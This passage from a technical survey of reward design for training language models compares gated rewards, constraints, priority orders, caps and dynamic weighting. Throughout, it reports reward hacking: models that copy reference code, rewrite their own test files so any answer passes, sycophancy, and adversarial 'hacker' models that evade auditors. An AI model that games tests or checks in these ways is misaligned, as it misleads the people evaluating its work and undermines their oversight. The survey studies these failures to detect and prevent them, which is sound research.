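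After these repairs, the average speed-up is 3.12 times and the median is 1.42. The median is the safer figure because the average covers all 250 KernelBench tasks, including any with the flaws that Lange and colleagues describe. But even a very large speed-up can be legitimate. On one task, the model made the program 64 times faster by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a calculation that gives the same result and needs much less computation. Rejecting every extreme score would discard discoveries like this one.

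Choosing the fastest passing program from a large collection raises the chance of picking a false pass. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore screens Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels before using it for comparison. For each problem, a reviewer examines the fastest kernel marked correct and moves on to the next fastest if that kernel games the test or merely calls PyTorch.

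### When false passes are the only passes

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write kernels with a hard gate:

$$R = q\left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

Here *q* is 1 for correct output and 0 otherwise, and *T* is running time. A response that calls the reference program produces the correct output at the reference's speed and earns about 1.3. A genuine kernel that runs half as fast earns 0.8.

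This kind of copying was frequent in early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some responses attempted a kernel but fell back on the reference if it failed. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model rarely writes a correct kernel, copies are likely to be the only responses that earn any reward, and standardising then reinforces them strongly. In their single-turn training, they sampled 16 responses per task. If only one of the 16 passes, it has an advantage of 3.75, whether it is a correct kernel or a copy.

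Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters so that genuine passes would be less rare. On tasks that combine several operations, this model still took a milder shortcut, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the ones that needed more computation to PyTorch. They then gave a reward of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's built-in operations. In the final evaluation, the trained model solved 82% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 56% before training.

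The stricter rule was probably still necessary. The trained model's speed-up averaged 0.40 over single attempts, with failures counted as 0, and 46% of the attempts succeeded. The best kernel in a successful attempt therefore averaged about 0.87 times the reference's speed, so copying the reference would still have earned more reward than typical honest work.

Baronio and colleagues tried partial credit, the usual remedy when few responses pass, by rewarding kernels for compiling or running without a crash. It did not help, because the model produced kernels that compiled but did not give correct results.

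False passes can occur without a speed reward. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined AutoTriton, a model that other researchers had trained for correctness alone. About 10% of AutoTriton's programs for the simplest KernelBench tasks were hacks, such as programs that defined a kernel but never used it. Its training included a rule against programs without a kernel, but the rule only checked for a marker in the code's text.

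Liu and colleagues instead record which kernels run, and they treat a program as incorrect if none do. They also cap the speed-up they count at 3 times. Their reward is *q* times (1 + speed-up), so when *q* is 1, the cap lowers the reward for an apparent speed-up of 18 from 19 to 4. That is still more than the 2.2 given for a genuine speed-up of 1.2. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a logarithmic scale that stops at 16 times, and rewards speed only if a program compiles and passes every test.

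A kernel can run without doing anything useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack that appeared in training, including kernels that pass their input through unchanged and kernels whose results the program ignores. Programs with these kernels can still give correct output, so more test inputs would not expose them. The designer has to check separately that the model's own code does the main work, as *TritonRL* (2025) does with additional verifiers.

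Even a genuine kernel may provide little speedup. In *Dr. Kernel*, the share of correct programs at least as fast as the reference rose steadily during training, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model was replacing a minor operation and leaving the slow parts unchanged, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. They then added rewards based on a profile of how much running time each part takes.

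*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests kernels inside the complete software framework that would use them, because testing a kernel in isolation cannot fully show whether it will be correct and fast in use. The kernels also cannot modify the code that evaluates them.

### Multiplying by a second check

A second check can reverse the incentive if its errors differ from those of the first. If the second check in the opening example accepts 90% of the honest solutions that pass the tests but only 20% of the shortcuts, the expected reward becomes 0.70 for the honest solution and 0.28 for the shortcut.

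Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, obtain such a check from examples of good responses. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell these demonstrations from the responses of the model in training. The reward is

$$R = q \cdot D$$

where *q* is 1 if the response passes the usual test and *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration. Each factor works as a gate on the other, so a false pass earns little if the discriminator recognises it.

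One test of VARL used an arithmetic puzzle called countdown code. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns both a solution file and the test file that will check it. It is told to leave the test file unchanged, but it can alter the test so that any solution passes. With the test result as the only reward, a 3-billion-parameter model altered the test in this way in more than 96% of its responses, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles that the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

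Damani and colleagues also tried adding *q* and *D*. This made a large difference on countdown code, where the sum still rewarded tampering after the discriminator had learned to detect it. The next table illustrates the difference for a group of eight responses, with assumed discriminator scores of 0.5 for an honest response and 0.05 for a tampered one.

| Kind of response | Number | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
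|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest, correct | 1 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| tampered test | 3 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| honest, wrong | 4 | 0.50 | −0.86 | 0 | −0.48 |

Both rules rank the honest success first, but only the sum makes tampering more likely. The product avoids this only because the group contains that one success. If that response had also failed, each tampered response would have an advantage of 1.21 under the product, because a reward of 0.05 is still higher than 0. At the initial success rate of 20%, about one in six groups of eight would contain no honest success if all puzzles were equally hard.

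Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them in a second experiment, where a 7-billion-parameter model corrected faulty programs. Small changes and correct programs are compatible goals, and this experiment had no easy exploit that multiplying would have suppressed. The demonstrations were corrections by human programmers, which usually change little. Training on test results alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs, while VARL kept the changes small and raised accuracy from 50% to 65%.

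On countdown code, tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise tampering once it became common. Their formula for an ideal discriminator fits the first part of this explanation:

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

Here ρ is the share of the demonstrations made up of a given kind of response, and π is that kind's share of the responses from the model in training. A tenth of the demonstrations, which came from another language model, contained tampering. If half of the trained model's responses tampered, *D* would be 0.17 for tampering and 0.64 for honest work. But at a tampering rate of 1%, *D* would be 0.91 for tampering and 0.48 for honest work, so the reward would push tampering back up towards its share of the demonstrations. The measured 1% therefore needs another explanation. Perhaps the model's tampering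 looked different from the tampering in the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method always prevents hacking.

### Scaling the reward by an auditor's confidence

When a reward model supplies the quality score, a designer can train a second network to detect responses that exploit it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, call this network the auditor and use

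$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where *R* is the reward model's score, *A* is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how strict the gate is. This gate controls the quality reward itself.

The auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input, rather than the response itself. These activations can differ between a good response and an exploit even when both receive the same score. Beigi and colleagues train the auditor against a language model called the hacker, which learns to get high scores without being detected. The auditor learns from responses that people preferred and from hacker responses that score suspiciously well. Old exploits are repeated during training so that the auditor does not forget them.

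They then used the auditor in ordinary training on three kinds of exploit. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user who is wrong, length bias means writing more than necessary, and code gaming means satisfying the visible tests without solving the problem. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Exploit | γ | Reward kept by genuine responses | Reward kept by exploits | Before training | Ordinary training | With auditor |
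|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | 2 | 81.8% | 6.1% | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| length bias | 2 | 78.8% | 5.4% | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 157 tokens |
| code gaming | 3 | 80.5% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The shares of reward kept are for responses with high original scores. Compared with ordinary training, helpfulness fell only from 79.2 to 78.6, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. The auditor removed most of the harm caused by training, but code gaming was still almost five times as common as before training.

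An imperfect auditor can be enough because the exponent widens the gap between its scores for genuine responses and exploits. On a balanced set, its average confidence was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these values gives 0.79 and 0.04, which turns a fourfold difference into an eighteenfold one.

A stricter gate also reduces the reward for genuine responses more. At γ = 4, a response with a confidence of 0.89 would keep only 63% of its reward. The auditor's confidence would also outweigh quality more often. If two genuine responses have confidences of 0.95 and 0.80, the second needs a quality score 1.4 times as high to match the first at γ = 2, and twice as high at γ = 4. When Beigi and colleagues raised γ above the values in the table, exploits became rarer still, but usefulness declined.

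### When training works against the auditor

Beigi and colleagues stop updating the auditor before the main training begins. They argue that the auditor has already faced a hacker trying to evade it, and that ordinary training puts it under less pressure. But the gated reward also increases with the auditor's confidence, *A*. At γ = 2, an exploit that raises *A* from 0.21 to 0.30 doubles its reward. A fixed auditor is therefore another proxy that training can over-optimise.

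In one experiment, they trained the hacker on the gated reward, the same product that the main training uses, instead of its usual objective. Its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. This supports their claim that the product draws a model towards genuine responses, but the hacker still found many exploits while optimising it.

Their explanation for why the auditor works better than a simpler remedy is also doubtful. When they retrained the reward model on the hacker's responses, code gaming fell only to 32.3%. They attribute the gap to timing, since retraining is a one-time repair that training can get around, while the auditor acts throughout. But the auditor is also fixed during training. Its advantage more likely comes from its access to the reward model's internal activations.

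VARL keeps updating its discriminator, so it can respond to a new exploit after the exploit has begun to spread. These updates also change the reward during training, which causes instability that Damani and colleagues report reducing but not eliminating. The two methods were not tested on the same task, so it is unknown which remains more effective over a long run.

A fixed auditor also has difficulty with new kinds of exploit. An auditor trained on sycophancy or length bias detected the other of the two fairly well, but transfer to or from code gaming was weak, with detection scores between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exploits spread more easily than the ability to detect them. A hacker trained only on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7% without any reward for it.

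*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar contest for checkers made of ordinary code, in which a hacker looks for exploits and a fixer repairs the checker. In the paper's audit of 1,968 tasks for AI agents, frontier models given only the task description could exploit the checker in 323 of them, or 16%. That figure measures how many checkers are vulnerable, not how often models exploit them in normal use. The evaluation organisation METR has described cases in which frontier models exploited visible tests or the evaluation software. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) warns that these cases show that the behaviour occurs, but not how common it is.

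## Constraints, strict priority and other defences

A gate acts on the reward of each response. Other defences set a target for the model's average behaviour, rank the objectives in a fixed order, limit the size of a reward, or change the reward weights during training. Some could replace a gate, and others address weaknesses that a gate leaves.

### A floor on average quality

Constrained optimisation lets the designer state a required level instead of a weight. To make a model faster while protecting quality, the designer maximises average speed subject to a floor τ on average quality:

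$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[s] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[q] \ge \tau$$

The usual method turns the floor into a reward term with an adjustable weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Each response earns *s* + λ*q*, and after every step

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \bar{q})\big)$$

where *q̄* is the average quality in the batch and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while quality is below the floor and falls while it is above. The designer doesn't have to guess a weight, and the weight adapts as the model changes.

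The weakness is that the floor applies only to the average. Suppose the floor is 0.8, correct responses have a speed of 0.2, and worthless ones a speed of 1. The last column uses a hard gate with a weight of 1.

| Model | Mean quality | Mean speed | Meets the floor | Mean gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always correct and slow | 1.0 | 0.20 | yes | 1.20 |
| 80% correct and slow, 20% worthless and fast | 0.8 | 0.36 | yes | 0.96 |

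Both models meet the floor, so the faster one scores higher under the constrained objective, even though it fails a fifth of the time. The gate applies to each response, so the model that is always correct scores higher under it. Raising the floor to 0.99 would still allow one worthless response in a hundred.

At each step, the constrained reward is also a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/λ on speed. In the earlier example of eight responses, λ must reach 4 before the fast wrong responses lose their positive advantage. As with any weighted sum, no value of λ helps in a group where every response is wrong.

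A floor can counteract brevity that is learned on easy prompts and spreads to hard prompts where every response fails, which a gate cannot do. The falling average would raise the multiplier and shift the whole batch towards quality. The two combine well because the gate orders responses within a group and the floor responds to a decline across the batch.

### Constrained training of language models

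In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop training from over-optimising several imperfect rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured a reply's overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics as a proxy for human judgement.

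As training pushed either reward up, this evaluation first rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. They made the proxy points θᵢ into targets and had the model stay as close as possible to its original version while hitting them:

$$\min\ \mathrm{KL} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \theta_i$$

With an equality constraint, the multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down when it exceeds its target. This version and one with floors both scored higher than Proximal Policy Optimization with tuned fixed weights, over five runs each. With floors, the intent reward kept rising past its target, which may explain why that version scored slightly lower than the equality version. Targets set 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

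Finding the proxy points took ten training runs and repeated access to the evaluation. A variant that searched for them within one longer run also did well but still needed that access, which Moskovitz and colleagues call a weakness of all their methods. The evidence comes from one small model and one task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline, with a single learned reward model instead of the two rewards.

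Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) added constraints to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. In their method, the designer sets how often the model may break a rule, for instance in at most 1% of cases. They found that standardising the summed reward interferes with the multipliers. This is clearest when a group's responses all earn the same task reward and differ only in whether they break the rule. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the multiplier λ, so raising λ from 1 to 10 changes nothing.

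To fix this, they standardise the reward and each constraint separately and then apply the multipliers, much as GDPO does with weights. They report that the model then kept closer to its constraints in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with equal or better task performance. But they acknowledge that this method no longer optimises exactly the stated problem. A single violation among 16 responses has a standardised value of 3.75, but if half the group breaks the rule, the value for each violation is only 0.97.

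### A constrained run against a gated reward

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison with gating. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about spatial relations in images. When they rewarded only the answer and its format, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

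They therefore maximised this task reward subject to three floors. Reasoning had to agree with the answer in 95% of correct responses, 95% of its claims about the image had to be accurate, and the boxes that the model drew around objects had to score at least 0.7 for their match with the true regions. For comparison, they built two ordinary rewards. With *c* for consistent reasoning, *f* for format and *g* for the match of the boxes, these were

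$$\begin{aligned} R_{\text{additive}} &= \tfrac{1}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}\,q\,c + \tfrac{1}{3}\,f g \\ R_{\text{multiplicative}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f g \end{aligned}$$

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Contradictory reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| answer and format only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| additive reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| multiplicative reward | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| floor on consistency only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
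| all three rewards, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| all three floors, adjustable multipliers | 67.2 | 1.7 |

Despite its name, the additive reward gates consistency, because *c* counts only when the answer is correct. It removed most of the contradictions with almost no loss of accuracy. The multiplicative reward gives a correct answer with contradictory reasoning no more than a wrong answer. This may explain its lower accuracy, but it doesn't explain why contradictions remained so common. In both formulas, the last term rewards well-placed boxes whether or not the answer is right.

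The constrained runs did better than both, but the floors don't account for most of the improvement. These runs also standardised each reward separately, and they reached 66.3% accuracy even with fixed multipliers, which enforce no floor. Adjusting the multipliers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point and left slightly more contradictions. A fair test would standardise the gated reward in the same way, but Kancheti and colleagues report no such run.

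Their method also has a gate, since it measures consistency and the accuracy of visual claims only on correct answers. Otherwise, a model could meet the minimums for both with wrong answers that are coherent and well described. The adjustable length penalty in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* is also gated on quality.

The multipliers moved slowly. With Kancheti and colleagues' step size of 0.05, a shortfall of 0.2 raises λ by 0.01 per step, so λ takes 100 steps to double from its starting value of 1. A larger step size would change λ faster but could make it overshoot. A gate has no such delay because it applies from the first response.

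### Strict priority

A lexicographic order compares two options as a dictionary orders words, looking at speed only when quality is tied. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, added thresholds, so that anything above the required level counts as equally good. Applied to single responses with a threshold *t*, the rule places *a* above *b* if

$$\min(q_a, t) > \min(q_b, t), \quad \text{or if these are equal and } s_a > s_b$$

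Like a hard gate, this rule ranks every passing response above every failing one. Above the threshold, it protects quality less than a hard gate does, because it ignores quality. With a threshold of 0.7, it ranks a response with quality 0.72 and speed 0.6 above one with quality 0.95 and speed 0.5. A hard gate with a weight of 0.5 on speed gives them rewards of 1.02 and 1.20, so it ranks the higher-quality response first.

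A rule that gives correctness strict priority still lets speed break ties below the threshold, which a gate does not. This matters most when correctness is pass-or-fail, because all wrong responses tie and the rule ranks them by speed. The rule can therefore produce the same pressure towards fast wrong answers early in training as a weighted sum.

The original methods apply the priority order to a policy's expected results, not to single responses. Strict priority then means improving expected quality first and expected speed only afterwards. A hard gate does not enforce this, because it opens for each response separately.

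Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for this kind of priority. With two objectives, the second stage solves

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[s] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[q] \ge q^{*} - \varepsilon$$

where *q*\* is the best average quality the model can reach and ε is a small tolerance. Their policy-gradient versions again use multipliers. The designer no longer has to choose the floor, because training estimates *q*\*.

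That estimate is the method's weak point for a large language model, because quality may keep improving slowly for thousands of steps and training never clearly reaches *q*\*. If the tolerance is too small, speed has almost no influence, and if it is large, the method becomes an ordinary floor on average quality. Neither work tested language models, so they offer no comparison with a gated reward. A designer can approximate the idea by adding a gated speed reward only after quality has levelled off, much as the Kimi Team delayed its length reward. CONCUR's order constraint instead applies strict priority within each group.

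Leng and colleagues also point to methods that enforce a priority on the gradients. If the gradient for speed, *g*ₛ, opposes the gradient for quality, *g*_q, such a method can remove the opposing part:

$$g_s \leftarrow g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q \rVert^2}\, g_q \quad \text{if } g_s \cdot g_q < 0$$

A small enough step to improve speed then does not lower quality. But the method needs a separate gradient for each reward, and He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, consider that the extra passes through the model take too much compute for large-scale training. The method may also have little to remove, since Lu and Jiang measured nearly orthogonal gradients even in runs where the objectives clearly interfered. And when a batch contains no correct response, the correctness reward provides no gradient to protect.

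### Paying only up to a target

A cap stops rewarding speed beyond a level *c* that the designer considers fast enough:

$$R = q + w \cdot \min(s, c)$$

Capping the speed reward removes the incentive for extreme behaviour, such as omitting all reasoning. In the eight-response example, a cap of 0.5 reduces the total push against the five slow responses from −1.125 to −0.19, and a cap of 0.4 removes it. But a cap does not depend on quality. If three fast and five slow responses are all wrong, a cap of 0.4 leaves their advantages unchanged, because standardising restores the difference that the cap reduced.

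Capping a gated speed reward helps counter the policy's tendency to settle just above the quality bar. In the earlier example, the bar is 0.7, the weight is 0.5 and the fastest response of quality *q* has a speed of 0.9 − 3(*q* − 0.7). Without a cap, the response with the highest reward has a quality of exactly 0.7. If the designer stops rewarding speed above 0.45, the best response has a quality of 0.85, because a faster response would have lower quality and earn no extra reward for speed. A cap also limits the damage from a faulty timer, as does the limit on counted speed-ups in *Dr. Kernel*.

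Designers can cap the main reward too. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, trained an image generator on a learned preference score *r* with the loss

$$\max(0,\ \lambda - r)$$

Here λ is a fixed target, not a multiplier. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising min(*r*, λ), so once an image's score reaches the target, the loss no longer pushes it higher. Liang and colleagues chose this loss because maximising such a score directly often leads to reward hacking. It addresses over-optimisation of the quality score itself, which a gate does nothing to stop.

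However, a cap does not distinguish a real score of λ from a false one. It also does not hold a reward at its target if something else pushes the reward higher, as happened to the intent reward in Moskovitz and colleagues' version with floors. A cap on quality must also be well above the gate's threshold. If both are 0.7, the rewards for passing responses differ only by speed, so there is no incentive to improve quality further.

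### Weights that change during training

Dynamic weighting keeps the sum but adjusts it as training proceeds. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one method keeps the designer's weights and multiplies every reward in a training step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

where Δ*HV* measures how far the latest version of the model extends the best combinations of accuracy, conciseness and clarity found so far. The factor is 0.5 when the model finds nothing new and can approach 2 when it does.

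Lu and colleagues compared this with fixed weights on mathematics problems, using three training algorithms and three sets of weights. Accuracy rose in seven of the nine comparisons, with changes ranging from −1.0 to +1.8 percentage points. All three objectives improved in four of the comparisons.

The largest gain came with GRPO, which is suspicious because the factor is the same for every response in a step, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel it. If the implementation standardised in the usual way, that 1.8-point difference arose by chance, and most of the other differences are smaller, so they could have too. In algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation, the factor changes the size of the update but not the balance between objectives, so it cannot stop an easy reward from crowding out a hard one.

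Lu and colleagues' second method uses gradients to estimate which objective contributes most to overall improvement, and shifts weight towards it. They report that it reached better combinations of the three objectives than fixed weights did, in fewer steps. They intend it for cases where the designer has stated no preferences, so it does not give correctness priority.

He and colleagues weight each reward by how much it still varies relative to its mean:

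$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

The reasoning is that a reward that the model has already learned hardly varies, so its remaining differences are mostly noise. The method needs only means and standard deviations, which cost almost nothing to compute. These are the overall accuracies on a test of tool use, averaged over four evaluation runs:

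| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32.6 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.3 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.6 |

All four differences favour SAW, but none exceeds about one point. In this task, the model learned correctness before format, so SAW moved weight from correctness to format, the opposite of what a designer who puts correctness first would choose.

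The table shows when this becomes dangerous by comparing SAW's weight on speed, relative to correctness, with the largest weight at which a fast wrong response has no positive advantage. For pass-or-fail correctness with pass rate *p*, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). For speed, the table keeps the coefficient of variation at 0.77, as in the example of eight responses, and the mean at 0.5.

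| Pass rate | Weight under SAW | Largest safe weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 3.4 | 1.9 |

SAW gives speed too much weight both when correct responses are rare and when almost all responses are correct. He and colleagues let the designer multiply in fixed priority weights, but this brings back the problem of choosing weights. CTWA at least lets the designer set a higher target for accuracy.

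A gate combines easily with dynamic weights because it keeps passing responses ahead of failing ones at any weight. When Leng and colleagues tested SAW on their gated rewards, SAW changed the average score by −0.1, −0.4 and +0.6 points on their three models compared with GDPO, far less than CONCUR-T did. One likely reason is that SAW sets one weight for a whole batch, so it cannot treat groups that contain only correct responses differently from other groups.

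### Rewards for progress that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer is potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each stage of the work is, and pays the discounted change in it:

$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

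For a language model, *x* is the prompt plus the text written so far, *x'* is the same text after the next step, and γ is the discount factor, which is usually 1. The potential Φ is zero once the response is finished. If a proof's potential starts at 0, rises to 0.4 and then to 0.7 before the proof ends, the bonuses are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.7, which sum to zero. In general, the sum is −Φ(start), which is the same for every response to a prompt, so shaping cannot change which response is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of bonus gives this guarantee in every environment.

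A preference for speed cannot take this form, because it is meant to change which response is best. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −*c* times the number of tokens written. Each token then lowers the reward by *c*, but the final step adds the whole amount back, so length does not change the total. If the final step did not add it back, length would lower the total, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

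Shaping therefore can't replace a gate, but it could help where very few responses pass one. For long tasks, Verma advised rewarding confirmed progress outside the gate, which risks crowding out the task. If the designer instead rewards progress as a change in potential, an agent that stops halfway loses the reward it had gained. This works only with algorithms that assign credit to separate steps. GRPO as described here scores the whole response, so the shaping rewards cancel before they reach the advantage, and a group of failed responses still provides no learning signal.
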